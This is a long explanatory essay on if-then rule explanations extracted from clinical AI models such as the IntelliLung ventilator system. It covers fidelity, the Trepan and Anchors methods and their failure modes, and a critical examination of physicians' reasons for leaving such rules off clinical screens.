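# Rule-based explanations of learned models in medicine: the false sense of understanding and the case for leaving them out

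## What a rule-based explanation is and who reads it

A rule-based explanation is a short if-then statement or small decision tree that describes how a computer program reached its output. In medicine, the program is often a clinical decision support system (CDSS), which gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a patient. The reader is then a doctor or nurse who has to decide whether to follow that output.

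*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a display, designed for German intensive care. The system recommends settings for a mechanical ventilator, the machine that breathes for patients who cannot breathe on their own. It runs on a tablet beside the ventilator's monitor. The main screen shows the recommended settings, a warning if an input value looks highly unusual, and a traffic light with a percentage for how certain the system is. A button opens a second screen, which repeats the recommendation and shows a rule under one of several tabs. An invented example of such a rule is "If carbon dioxide in the arterial blood is above 55 mmHg and blood pH is below 7.30, then set the ventilator to 22 breaths a minute."

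The designers also drew the rule as a decision tree, with blue lines marking the path to this patient's recommendation. Both versions were mock-ups to show clinicians the format. Jung and colleagues used synthetic patient values and kept the design independent of any particular algorithm. They describe the rule as a simplified one that approximates how the system calculated its recommendation, and most of the problems with such rules come from that approximation.

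### Why nobody can simply read the model

The recommendation in such a system comes from a learned model, a program that gets its input-output behaviour from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The German screens belong to IntelliLung, an EU-funded project. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes candidate models for it. Each takes in 26 variables, including blood pressure, heart rate, blood gases, age and weight, and outputs six ventilator settings, such as the breathing rate and the share of oxygen in the air. The data came from 12,572 patients in European and American hospitals and covered about 1.25 million hours of ventilation.

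The training method, offline reinforcement learning, assigns a score to each hour in old records. The score is higher when measurements such as blood pH and oxygen stay inside ranges that clinicians marked as safe, and when the patient survives and comes off the ventilator sooner. The model learns from these scores to estimate which settings will give a patient in a given state the highest total score over the following hours.

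The result is a set of neural networks, each with four layers of 256 units. Connecting the four layers takes 3 × 256 × 256, or 196,608, numerical weights, and no single weight represents a rule like "high carbon dioxide calls for faster breathing". An engineer could print all the weights and still be unable to explain why this patient got 22 breaths a minute. Such a model is usually called a black box. Its opposite, a glass-box or inherently interpretable model, is simple enough for a person to trace each prediction by hand.

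IntelliLung is still being tested. Yousuf and colleagues evaluated their models only on past records and list explaining the model's choices as future work. The Technische Universität Dresden is recruiting 530 patients for an observational study of the system, according to Decentrialz's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, a copy of the trial registry entry updated in April 2026.

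A post hoc explanation is a simpler account of what an opaque model did, built by a separate method after training. The method typically feeds the model varied inputs and records the outputs. The clinician gets a one-sentence reason, but the explanation doesn't change how the model works and may not match what the model computes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large language models in medicine, repeats the warning that a fluent explanation need not be faithful to the computation behind the answer. This warning applies to written explanations in general.

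### One recommendation explained in three ways

Suppose the invented patient has an arterial carbon dioxide of 62 mmHg and a blood pH of 7.26, and the system recommends 22 breaths a minute. The rule above is one explanation. It ties conditions with thresholds to an output, so it also implies that any patient with carbon dioxide over 55 mmHg and a pH under 7.30 should get the same recommendation.

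An attribution explanation of the same output would read: "Carbon dioxide contributed 45 per cent to this recommendation, blood pH 30 per cent, and the remaining inputs the rest." Many papers call this feature importance, and Jung and colleagues put it under another tab of their second screen, as a bar chart of the seven most important inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the model's average prediction and adds a positive or negative amount for each input, so that the total equals the prediction for this patient. An attribution has no thresholds, so a doctor learns that carbon dioxide mattered but not what the system would do at 50 mmHg.

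A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "If carbon dioxide had been 50 mmHg instead of 62, the system would have recommended 16 breaths a minute." It describes how the program would behave. A clinician interviewed by Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) in *Clinicians' Voice* pointed out that a different value changes the model's prediction, but that this does not always carry over to the patient. *Beyond Accuracy* also distinguishes whether the facts in an explanation really support the current answer from whether a model can identify a realistic change that would call for another answer. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

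Röber and colleagues showed the three forms side by side to the 11 Dutch clinicians in their study. They made up a data set of 200 intensive-care patients with five measurements, X1 to X5, and chose the values arbitrarily so that medical knowledge would not interfere. The model predicted that one patient would survive. In the attribution chart, X5 lowered that patient's predicted risk of death the most. The counterfactual showed that the prediction would change to death if X1 fell from 4 to 2 and X3 rose from 2 to 5.

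The rules in that exercise worked differently. There were four, each with a weight, and three applied to the patient. Two pointed to survival, with weights of 1.0 and 0.3, and one pointed to death, with a weight of 0.7, so the model predicted survival by 1.3 to 0.7. That sum is the model's entire computation, so a clinician who redoes it by hand must get the same prediction. A rule that a post hoc method extracts from a neural network looks much the same, but a clinician who applies it by hand may get a different prediction from the network's.

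The three sentences about the invented patient are local explanations, because each explains one output for one person. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its patients. The rules of a glass-box model provide both kinds of explanation. Röber and colleagues note that explanations of a black box are typically only local, though researchers can also fit a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree that imitates the black box's outputs.

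Readers can easily miss this distinction on a screen. In the tree version of the German mock-up, the blue path is a local explanation, but the other branches seem to show what the system would do for someone else. Whether readers can interpret them that way depends on which cases the designers fitted the tree to and how often the tree agrees with the model (its fidelity), and a nurse glancing at the tablet sees neither.

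### Three kinds of medical rule

Medical software used if-then rules long before it used neural networks. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections using several hundred rules that its developers wrote with specialists. When a user asked why, the program could display the rule it was applying. If the carbon dioxide sentence came from such an expert system, it would be based on the judgement of a specialist who treats such patients and who might be wrong but could defend it.

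The same sentence could also be a validated clinical rule, one that researchers have tested on patients other than those they derived it from. The Ottawa ankle rules, which help emergency doctors decide who needs an X-ray, are a familiar example. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, distinguish two stages of testing. In internal validation, researchers hold back some of the original patients' data, or repeatedly reshuffle it, to see whether the result is reproducible. In external validation, they test the rule on patients from other hospitals or years.

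Alkan and colleagues give the example of a tool that estimates the risk of continuing symptoms after a first episode of psychosis. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, it scored 0.74 in internal validation and 0.73 in external validation, on patients from other sites. The tool calculates a risk rather than applying an if-then rule, but rules are called "validated" after the same kind of test. Alkan and colleagues add that studies reporting both internal and external validation are still relatively scarce.

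If an algorithm extracted the sentence from a learned model, the sentence is based on the model's behaviour on some set of cases. The people who made the rule can report how often the model's output stays the same when the rule's conditions hold (its precision) and how many patients meet those conditions (its coverage). Neither figure measures how patients fared. A good trial result for the model would add little support for the rule, because the trial would have tested the model's recommendations, and the rule departs from those in some cases.

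A rule can describe its model perfectly and still recommend poor treatment. In *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024) trained a decision tree to choose ventilator settings, using records of 10,739 ventilation episodes. The tree is itself the model, so its rules describe the model exactly. Some of them make clinical sense. For patients with carbon dioxide of 92.1 mmHg or more, the tree sets the pressure in the lungs at the end of each breath to 10 cmH2O if systolic blood pressure is at least 96, and to 5 if it is lower. This fits with the fact that high pressure in the chest can lower blood pressure.

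Other splits are odd. The tree's main division by carbon dioxide puts everyone between 19.5 and 92.1 mmHg into one middle group, before dividing them further by other measurements. Lee and colleagues remark that clinicians usually aim for very different ranges, and that many of the tree's splits do not match expected physiology. The clinicians working on IntelliLung marked 28 to 55 mmHg as the safe range. A trainee who memorised the tree's thresholds would learn how the tree groups patients, but could not rely on those thresholds as clinical targets.

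Whether a rule on a screen describes the model is a separate question from whether it describes patients. MYCIN's rules necessarily described the program, because it ran on them, but specialists had to judge whether they described patients. With an extracted rule, both questions are open, and readers can't tell this from its wording.

### The readers

Jung and colleagues identified two main groups of users for the ventilator system: resident physicians, and intensive-care nurses with the authority to change a patient's settings. They recruited four of each. The physicians were anaesthesiology residents with clinical and research experience of ventilation, and they had helped to develop the system. Jung and colleagues did not formally ask about the physicians' knowledge of AI but assume that they had some.

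All four nurses had worked in intensive care for at least nine years and rated their experience of choosing ventilator settings as "a lot", the top of a four-point scale. Three reported "little" experience with AI-based decision support, and one reported none.

These nurses are clinical experts but near beginners with the model, which is probably common. Röber and colleagues report that medical education in the Netherlands includes no required classes on AI or AI-based medical devices, and they warn that users without this background often take an explanation to be a statement of cause and effect. Even a consultant with thirty years in intensive care may never have learned what a surrogate model is.

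Conversely, a data scientist may know exactly how a rule was extracted from a network and have no idea whether 92.1 mmHg is a sensible place to divide patients. The term "non-expert" should therefore specify whether the person lacks expertise in machine learning, the clinical task, or both. Someone who knows ventilation but not models can spot a strange threshold, yet may still believe that the rule is how the system works. A data scientist unfamiliar with ventilation will expect the rule to be an approximation but can miss the strange threshold. Jung and colleagues reported that the German physicians worried about users with "a low level of expertise", but did not record which kind of expertise the physicians meant.

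Patients and their families often lack both kinds of expertise. According to CORDIS's *AI-driven lung support decisions*, a summary on the European Commission's research portal, IntelliLung will also help caregivers explain the chosen treatment to patients and relatives. CORDIS's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, the project's report for the period to February 2024, describes a separate digital tool for this, with information tailored to the individual. A family could still hear a rule from the clinicians' screen if a nurse repeats it as the reason for a setting, and the nurse could easily leave out that the rule is an approximation.

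The four German physicians wanted the rule left off the screen because it would give "false security" and users could learn relationships from it that nobody has validated. Some of the Dutch clinicians, who saw rules that were the model itself, valued them because seeing the mechanism made a prediction more "believable" and gave them something concrete to base a decision on. The two sides disagree about whether a reader understands the model or only feels that they do, and about how either affects the patient's care.

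## How rules are extracted from a model and what they leave out

One way to extract if-then rules from a learned model is to fit a small decision tree that imitates the model across all patients. Another is to start from a single patient and search for a few conditions that are enough to keep the model's output the same. Both methods use only the model's outputs, and the rules they produce are incomplete.

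### Fitting a short tree to the model's outputs

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced Trepan, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. Trepan first runs the training patients' data through the network and replaces each patient's true diagnosis with the network's output. The tree then learns to predict these outputs, and the true diagnoses are not used again.

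The tree starts as a single leaf that covers everyone. Trepan compares possible splits, such as "age over 60", and picks the one that best separates the patients the network labels yes from those it labels no. Most tree-building algorithms run short of patients near the bottom of the tree, because every split divides them into smaller groups. Trepan avoids this by making up patients who meet all the conditions on the path so far and querying the network about them. Craven and Shavlik set it to consider at least 1,000 real and made-up patients before each split.

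At each step, Trepan splits the leaf with the most patients on whom the tree and the network disagree. It stops when nearly all the patients in each leaf get the same output from the network, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits. A larger tree can match the network more closely but is harder to read.

They then measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the tree gives the same output as the network. On records of 303 heart-disease patients, fidelity was 94.1 per cent. The network was correct for 84.5 per cent of patients, the extracted trees for 81.8 per cent, and trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the diagnoses for 71.0 per cent. A tree that imitates a good network can therefore be more accurate than one learned without a network.

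Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, used the same idea to produce an ordered list of rules for experts who know little about machine learning. The lists' fidelity to neural networks was about 95 per cent on breast-cancer data and just under 90 per cent on diabetes data. Drawing more simulated cases generally raised fidelity but also made the lists much longer. Ming and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, 60 rules, whereas the German ventilator screen showed one rule.

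### Where a tree with 88 per cent fidelity fails

In an invented example, a model outputs yes or no to starting mechanical ventilation, and an engineer fits a decision tree with three leaves to its outputs on 1,000 patients. The tree gives yes if carbon dioxide in the arterial blood is above 55 mmHg. Otherwise, it gives yes if oxygen saturation is below 88 per cent, and no if it is not.

Of the 1,000 patients, 100 have chronic lung disease. Some people with lung disease live with high carbon dioxide for years, and the model has learned to output no for them. The tree has no branch for this exception. It agrees with the model on 840 of the 900 patients without lung disease (93 per cent), but on only 40 of the 100 with it. The other 60 all have carbon dioxide above 55, so the tree outputs yes and the model outputs no.

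Overall fidelity is (840 + 40) / 1,000, or 88 per cent. Fidelity is 40 per cent in the group where a mistaken yes could do the most harm, so a clinician would match the model more often in that group by doing the opposite of what the tree recommends.

Trepan's way of choosing splits can produce this result. After the split on carbon dioxide, 150 patients have a level above 55, and the tree disagrees with the model on 60 of them, which gives a score of 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. Suppose the remaining 850 patients include 170 disagreements. Their score is higher, at 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17, so Trepan splits that group next and cuts its disagreements to 60. The tree now has three leaves, which is its limit. One more split, on lung disease, would have removed the 60 disagreements in the group above 55 and raised fidelity to 94 per cent.

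The rate of agreement also depends on the patients. On a respiratory ward where 40 per cent have chronic lung disease, the same tree and model would agree on 0.6 × 93.3 + 0.4 × 40, or 72 per cent, of patients.

Ming and colleagues' display would show part of the problem, because it reports fidelity for each rule separately. The model agrees with "above 55, therefore yes" for 90 of the 150 patients the rule covers, and the display would show that 60 per cent in yellow, for medium fidelity. But users would still have to find out who the other 60 patients are. The display shows any rule above 80 per cent in green, for high fidelity, so a green rule can still misdescribe the model for almost one in five of the patients it covers.

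### Fidelity and medical correctness

So far the tree has only been compared with the model, and the model can be wrong. Suppose the model gives the medically right output for 900 of the 1,000 patients. The tree's output matches the model's for 880 patients and differs for 120. How many patients does the tree get right?

The output is yes or no, so whenever the model and the tree disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let w be the number of the 120 disagreements in which the tree is right. The model is right in the other 120 − w. Since the model is right for 900 patients in all, it is right in 900 − (120 − w) = 780 + w of the cases where the two agree, and the tree is right in those cases too. The tree is also right in w disagreements, so it is right for 780 + 2w patients in total.

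If w is 0, its lowest possible value, every departure from the model is a mistake and the tree is right for 780 patients. The highest possible value is 100, because the model makes only 100 errors. The tree then corrects all of them, adds 20 errors of its own and is right for 980. A tree with a fidelity of 88 per cent can therefore be much worse than the model or clearly better.

Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease trees disagreed with the network on 5.9 per cent of patients. By the same arithmetic, their accuracy could have been anywhere from 78.6 to 90.4 per cent. Their actual accuracy was 81.8 per cent, towards the lower end, so they corrected the network for roughly 1.6 per cent of patients and introduced a new error for 4.3 per cent.

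Researchers can measure both how closely rules match the judgments they imitate and how often the rules are correct. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* does this for decision trees that imitate human examiners, who judged whether tumours of a salivary gland were benign or malignant. It compares each tree's output with the examiner's own labels and, separately, with the diagnosis from tissue samples.

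Some papers treat a finding about the model as a finding about patients. *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction* (2025) fits a surrogate tree to a combination of several models. The tree splits on physical activity first, and the paper takes this to suggest that activity is the most influential factor in sorting patients by cardiovascular risk. The split shows which variable best divided the combined model's outputs, and data on patients would be needed to establish whether activity matters that much for their hearts.

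### Anchors: a rule built around one patient

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) objected to global surrogates because a simple model cannot capture all of a complex one, and users can't tell where the simple model is faithful. Their method explains individual cases instead of the whole model. For each case, it looks for a set of conditions, called an anchor, under which the output stays the same.

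Let x be the patient, f(x) the model's output for that patient, and A a set of conditions that the patient meets, such as "carbon dioxide above 55 and pH below 7.30". The method creates simulated patients z by keeping A true and changing the other values. The precision of the rule is

prec(A) = E[1(f(z) = f(x)) | A(z)].

The term 1(f(z) = f(x)) equals 1 if the simulated patient gets the same output as the real one and 0 otherwise. E is the average of this term over simulated patients who meet the conditions. If 96 of every 100 such patients get the same output, precision is 96 per cent.

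Nobody can query the model on every possible patient, so the method works with an estimate and requires

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, so a rule must have a precision of at least 95 per cent, and the chance that a less precise rule passes because of sampling error may be at most 5 per cent. Among the rules that pass, the method selects the one with the highest coverage, cov(A) = P(A(z)), which is the probability that a simulated patient drawn without restriction meets the rule's conditions.

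The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. For the invented patient with carbon dioxide of 62 mmHg and a pH of 7.26, the candidates for a first condition might be "carbon dioxide above 55", "pH below 7.30" and "age over 70". The method draws simulated patients for each candidate and queries the model on them. It needs more queries to separate two close candidates than to discard a poor one, so it divides them unequally. It keeps the best ten candidates, adds another condition to each and repeats.

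Suppose the rule that uses both carbon dioxide and pH gives the same output for 192 of 200 simulated patients, or 96 per cent. A rule with a true precision of 94 per cent could easily reach 192 by luck, so the method keeps drawing patients until there is enough evidence that the rule's precision is above or below 95 per cent.

A qualifying rule does not cover cases where its conditions fail. A nurse who reads "if carbon dioxide is above 55 and pH is below 7.30, then ventilate" may conclude that a patient with carbon dioxide of 50 should not be ventilated, but the search never tested that conclusion.

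The search can also end with a rule that is true but nearly useless. A rule that lists all the patient's values is always true, but it applies to almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one man near the model's dividing line, with a predicted probability of 57 per cent, the rule needed nine conditions, including his race, his occupation and an age between 28 and 37.

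Anchors still returns a rule in such cases. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that extracts its rules from a surrogate tree and may return none if the tree does not classify the patient with enough confidence. A clinician would find an empty tab on the ventilator screen frustrating, but would at least know that no short rule fits.

### The simulated patients affect the rule

Precision is an average over simulated patients, so it depends on how the engineer draws them. Trepan draws each variable separately from its own distribution in the training data, but in a real body the variables depend on one another. With carbon dioxide at 80 mmHg and bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L, for example, blood pH is about 7.10. A program that draws all three separately can create an impossible patient with those carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values and a pH of 7.40. The network still produces an output for this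 patient, and Trepan uses that output to build its tree.

Ming and colleagues estimate how the variables vary together before drawing samples, which avoids the worst combinations of values. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and take the rest of the row from another case. The borrowed values fit one another but may not fit the values that were kept.

Borrowing values from other patients can make a rule look more precise than it is, as an example with the 1,000 invented patients shows. Suppose the model outputs yes for everyone with carbon dioxide above 55 unless they have chronic lung disease, and the rule is "if carbon dioxide is above 55, then yes". Of the 150 patients who meet the condition, 60 have lung disease, so the rule holds for the other 90, a precision of 60 per cent. The simulated patients also have carbon dioxide above 55, but their other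 values come from any of the 1,000 patients. Only 100 of the 1,000 have lung disease, so the model outputs yes for 90 per cent of the simulated patients. An engineer who required a precision of 85 per cent would accept the rule if it were tested on the simulated patients and reject it if it were tested on the original ones. If the engineer required 95 per cent, the search would continue in both cases and could add the condition "no chronic lung disease".

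The same difficulty is easier to see in pictures. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and covered the rest with another image. They call the results "admittedly bizarre", but the network still labelled some of them beagles with high confidence. *GANchors* (2019) argues that such images do not represent the data the model was trained for, and proposes more realistic ones.

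The same method can draw its samples differently depending on the implementation. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of Anchors for text, reports that the official software does not draw samples the way the published paper describes. By default, the software also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation. A hospital that reads "explained with Anchors" in a product description would have to ask the manufacturer which version it used and where the simulated patients came from.

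### What a short rule cannot hold

The patients with lung disease illustrate an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on another. High carbon dioxide pushes the model towards yes in most people, but not in those with chronic lung disease. A tree with three leaves has two splits, so it can mention at most two variables, while the candidate models for the German ventilator system use 26. An Anchors rule for a patient without lung disease may include that fact as a condition, but the reader then learns nothing about what the model does for patients with the disease.

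Short rules also turn gradual effects into steps. Suppose a model's estimated probability that a patient needs ventilation is 49 per cent at a carbon dioxide level of 54 mmHg, 51 per cent at 56 and 90 per cent at 80. The rule "above 55, therefore yes" gives different answers for the patients at 54 and 56, whose estimated probabilities are almost identical, and the same answer for the patients at 56 and 80.

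The threshold may not come from the model. According to the Alan Turing Institute's description of Anchors, the method has to cut continuous values into ranges before it starts, which can lose information and create arbitrary thresholds. If an engineer cuts each variable into quarters, a threshold may be only the value that a quarter of the training patients exceeded. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and physicians a rule that included "heart rate greater than 92". Nothing in a patient need change at 92.

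Another problem is that a condition with only a lower limit suggests that the model's behaviour never changes above that limit. *CFIRE* (2025), which proposes its own rule method, notes this problem in rules from Anchors, whose ranges can be open at one end. For example, "carbon dioxide above 55" includes 200 mmHg, where the model may have seen no patients.

### Different rules for the same model

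Carbon dioxide and blood pH are usually correlated, so an engineer could replace the split at 55 mmHg with a split at a pH of 7.30 and get a tree with the same fidelity. Two trees that each match the model on 880 of 1,000 patients each differ from it on 120. If no patient is in both groups of 120, the trees disagree with each other on 240. A clinician who saw one tree would have no reason to suspect that the other existed, and a manufacturer could choose the tree that leaves out an awkward variable.

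*CFIRE* reports a case in which three extraction methods produced different rules for the same black box. It also tests the methods on 50 models because models with similar accuracy can work in different ways, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Retraining a hospital's model could therefore change the rules extracted from it even if its accuracy stayed the same.

A single method can produce rules that conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that two anchors with opposite outputs could apply to the same case, but thought it unlikely, partly because every anchor must be highly precise. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats their experiments on income, reoffending and loan data, with four types of model for each, and finds conflicting anchors in every combination of data and model. High precision doesn't rule this out. If two rules with opposite outputs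 each cover 200 people and are 95 per cent precise, each has up to 10 exceptions, so up to 20 people can meet the conditions of both. The data were not medical, but the same arithmetic applies to patients.

### Measurements on medical data

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, tested Anchors on four public health data sets. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. They recorded each rule's precision, coverage and number of conditions. They also added a little random noise to each patient's values, generated the rule again and measured how much its variables had changed, from 0 (the same variables) to 1 (none in common). The table gives their averages for a required precision of 95 per cent.

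| Data set | Precision | Coverage | Conditions per rule | Change after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 97% | 24% | 2.81 | 0.40 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye damage) | 94% | 1% | 13.89 | 0.56 |
| Breast cancer | 99% | 22% | 2.05 | 0.72 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 99% | 21% | 3.22 | 0.45 |

The average rule for eye damage in diabetes had almost 14 conditions and applied to one patient in a hundred. A clinician who worked through all 14 conditions would have a fairly precise account of the forest, but the forest was correct for only 68 per cent of test patients in that data set.

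The breast-cancer rules changed the most, although they look much better in other respects. They have two conditions, cover more than a fifth of the patients and almost always match the model. If a rule with two variables keeps one and swaps the other, the two versions share one of three variables, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average of 0.72 is slightly worse. Two nearly identical patients could therefore get the same output but noticeably different reasons for it.

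Qureshi and colleagues warn against reading this as a test of real variation between patients. They added the same noise to every coded value, including category codes, without checking that the result was medically possible. Anchors also samples at random, so some of the change may come from its search. A hospital could check this by generating the rule for the same patient twenty times without added noise.

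They also raised the required precision from 90 to 99 per cent, which cut coverage for early-stage diabetes from 36 to 19 per cent and lengthened the average rule from 2.12 conditions to 3.60. *ReasonX* reports the same loss of coverage in its own tests of Anchors. Designers who want rules that rarely misdescribe the model have to accept longer rules that apply to fewer patients.

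## The case for leaving rules out of clinical interfaces

Future users of the ventilator system helped choose the rules that the four physicians later rejected. Before designing the screens, Jung and colleagues gave users a questionnaire with rough sketches of 17 explanation concepts, ranging from a plain list of available measurements to counterfactuals. Based only on users' preferences, the researchers chose five for the design, including the attribution chart, the rule and the list of available measurements.

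Clinicians' answers to such questions can change. The Dresden group had already reported in *User-Centered Development of Explanation User Interfaces for AI-Based CDSS* (2024) that the explanation needs it identified at one centre differed from those nine physicians reported in a questionnaire after a multi-centre workshop. Rules' place on the shortlist is therefore weak evidence that clinicians need them. The rejection is also only an opinion, so the reasons behind it matter more than how many people held it.

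### The walkthroughs

The design drew on international standards and on a literature review that produced 64 recommendations for explanation interfaces (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems with Users in Mind*). A busy nurse could stop at the first of the two screens, while a colleague who wanted more could go on to the second. A large language model generated the patient values on the screens.

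Jung and colleagues invited five physicians from a research group that worked on IntelliLung, and four came. All four had taken part in earlier phases of the design, so some may have helped put the rules on the shortlist. The four nurses worked at the same hospital and had never seen the system.

In each session, a moderator showed a screen, let the participants study it in silence and then asked the group questions about it. For the attribution chart, for example, participants had to find the measurement with an importance of 80 per cent. The group then compared alternative versions and chose one. Each participant rated that version on five-point scales for how easy it was to understand, how well it suited everyday clinical work and how appealing it looked.

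For the rule, there was only one question: what information do you get from this view? The physicians answered correctly and preferred the if-then sentence to the decision tree. They then agreed that the rule should not be part of the interface "for this specific CDSS". The researchers' notes give three reasons:

- The rule would suggest that the system is simpler than it is.
- Users with little expertise could learn incorrect or clinically unvalidated rules without knowing it.
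- Explaining that the rules are approximations would take up additional resources.

Three of the four physicians rated the rule easy to understand and appealing, and the fourth gave no answer. All four rated it unsuitable for clinical work. These ratings are compatible, because a rule that is easy to understand could make someone believe that they understand the model. One physician wrote that the rule creates a "'false' sense of security or being able to understand the model".

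For the list of available inputs, the physicians chose the most detailed of three versions, which showed every value and when staff recorded it, so they weren't simply asking for a cleaner screen.

The four physicians' ratings are closer to one opinion than to four, because the physicians came from one research group and had just agreed aloud that the rule should be removed when they rated it. None of them treated a patient or decided a test case with the rule in front of them. Jung and colleagues did not measure errors or harm, and they warn that what clinicians think of an explanation may not match how it affects their decisions.

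The physicians were also predicting other people's mistakes, since they had helped develop the model and were themselves unlikely to think one sentence described all of it. The nurses, who knew ventilation well but had little experience of AI, would have been better test readers. Jung and colleagues had separated the two groups partly to stop physicians from influencing nurses, but they withheld the rules from the nurses because the physicians had objected so strongly.

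The nurses might have rejected the rules anyway, but for a different reason, since they wanted less information. They chose the shortest version of the input list, and three of the four complained in writing about too much information. They also doubted that nursing staff would use the attribution chart and said they would rather use only the first screen.

The study therefore provides a well-informed prediction of harm. Whether to act on it depends on the physicians' three reasons, each of which relies on unstated assumptions.

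### A simple rule for a complicated model

The first reason can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The rule leaves out most of what the model takes into account.
2. A reader who sees the rule will believe that the model is about as simple as the rule.
3. A reader who believes this will check the model's recommendations less carefully.
4. The rule does not help the reader enough to make up for the lost care.

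If all four claims are true, the rule should be left out of the interface. The first is safe to assume for a model with 26 inputs and a rule that includes two of them. The second is about psychology, and the experiments on readers' understanding test it more directly than a group discussion can.

The third premise could be wrong, because a reader who thinks a model is simple may trust it too little. The invented model from earlier recommends ventilation when carbon dioxide is above 55 mmHg, unless the patient has chronic lung disease. A doctor opens the explanation for a patient without lung disease and reads, "If carbon dioxide is above 55, then ventilate." She concludes that the system ignores lung disease and stops consulting it for patients with that condition, although the model has learned an exception for them.

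The physicians mentioned only false security. Their argument works better if the third premise is that a reader with too simple a picture of the model will misjudge when to rely on it, whether by relying on it too much or too little. But this makes the effect of showing a rule harder to predict, since the rule might increase reliance in one doctor and reduce it in another.

The fourth premise compares the rule's costs with its benefits, but the walkthrough could not measure the benefits. A rule could, for instance, help a nurse notice that someone had entered the wrong carbon dioxide value. The physicians may have thought that such cases were too rare to matter, or that the warning about unusual values would catch them.

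### Rules that clinicians take to other patients

The second reason is that clinicians may apply rules they learned from the system when they no longer have it. Suppose a nurse has often seen the rule that recommends 22 breaths a minute for high carbon dioxide and low pH. She moves to a hospital without the system and treats a patient with severe asthma who meets both conditions. People with severe asthma need a long time to breathe out, so if she follows the rule, air can build up in the patient's lungs, raise the pressure in the chest and lower blood pressure. The rule did not mention the state of the airways, although the model may have taken it into account.

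The argument behind this example has the following premises:

1. A rule with a threshold and a setting looks like a treatment rule.
2. Clinicians who see such rules repeatedly will remember some of them.
3. Nobody has tested the rules on patients.
4. Users with little expertise cannot tell this from the wording.
5. Some of these users will apply the rules without the system.

If these hold, some patients will get treatment based on an untested rule, and leaving the rule off the screen would prevent it.

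This argument holds even if nobody trusts the system too much, the model is excellent, and the nurse handled every recommendation sensibly.

The first premise is plausible, and the third is true of any rule that an algorithm extracts from a model and sends straight to a screen. Only experiments on what people learn from a model's rules can settle the second and the fifth. Whether the fourth holds depends on the kind of expertise. An experienced ventilation nurse might reject 22 breaths a minute for a patient with asthma even if she believed that the rule exactly described the system. A first-year resident may lack the clinical knowledge to do so, and a degree in computer science would not help him.

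A harder problem for the physicians' argument is that clinicians can also learn from a system that gives no reasons. A resident who sees it recommend about 22 breaths a minute for one patient after another with high carbon dioxide may work out much the same rule himself, and nobody has validated that rule either. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites evidence that junior clinicians defer to a model's output and argues that an opaque model can hold back their progress towards expertise. The physicians' argument therefore holds only if people learn something worse from the displayed rule than from the recommendations alone. That is probably true of exact thresholds. A resident who watches the recommendations will get a rough sense that high carbon dioxide calls for faster breathing, whereas the rule gives him "55" and "7.30" to remember.

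### The cost of a caveat

Designers could answer both arguments by telling users that the rule is only an approximation. The physicians respond with their third reason, which is that the rule would be acceptable only with such a caveat, but the caveat's drawbacks outweigh the rule's benefits, and designers should not add anything to a clinical screen that has more drawbacks than benefits.

The notes do not specify which resources the physicians had in mind. If they meant reading time, the amount is probably small. A unit with 20 ventilated patients and a new recommendation for each of them every hour would receive 480 recommendations a day. Reading a ten-second caveat every time would take the staff 80 minutes a day. But the rule is on a second screen, under a tab. If staff open it for one recommendation in 20, the total falls to four minutes a day for the whole unit.

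Showing rules in the interface would make training more expensive, since every new resident and nurse would have to learn what an approximation of a model is and where it fails. The hospital would also have to repeat the training whenever the manufacturer updated the model and its rules changed.

This third reason is the weakest of the three, because it depends on whether caveats work. If a sentence on the screen stops people from misreading the rule, four minutes a day is little time to spend on it. If people misread the rule anyway, the objection is that the rule misleads them, and the time spent on the caveat hardly matters. Experiments on warnings can show which is closer to the truth.

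### Why reject the rule and keep the chart?

The same physicians were happy to keep the attribution chart, which also simplifies the model. Most strongly agreed that it was appealing, easy to understand and suitable for clinical work. But the group asked how clinicians would interpret the chart or act on it, and one physician wrote, "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?" They suggested removing the numbers from the axis because the relative lengths of the bars mattered more than the exact values.

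Jung and colleagues do not explain why the physicians treated the two formats so differently. One possible justification is that a rule, unlike a chart, resembles a clinical instruction. Neither the physicians nor Jung and colleagues propose this, and the study did not test it. The analysis below applies each of the physicians' reasons to both formats.

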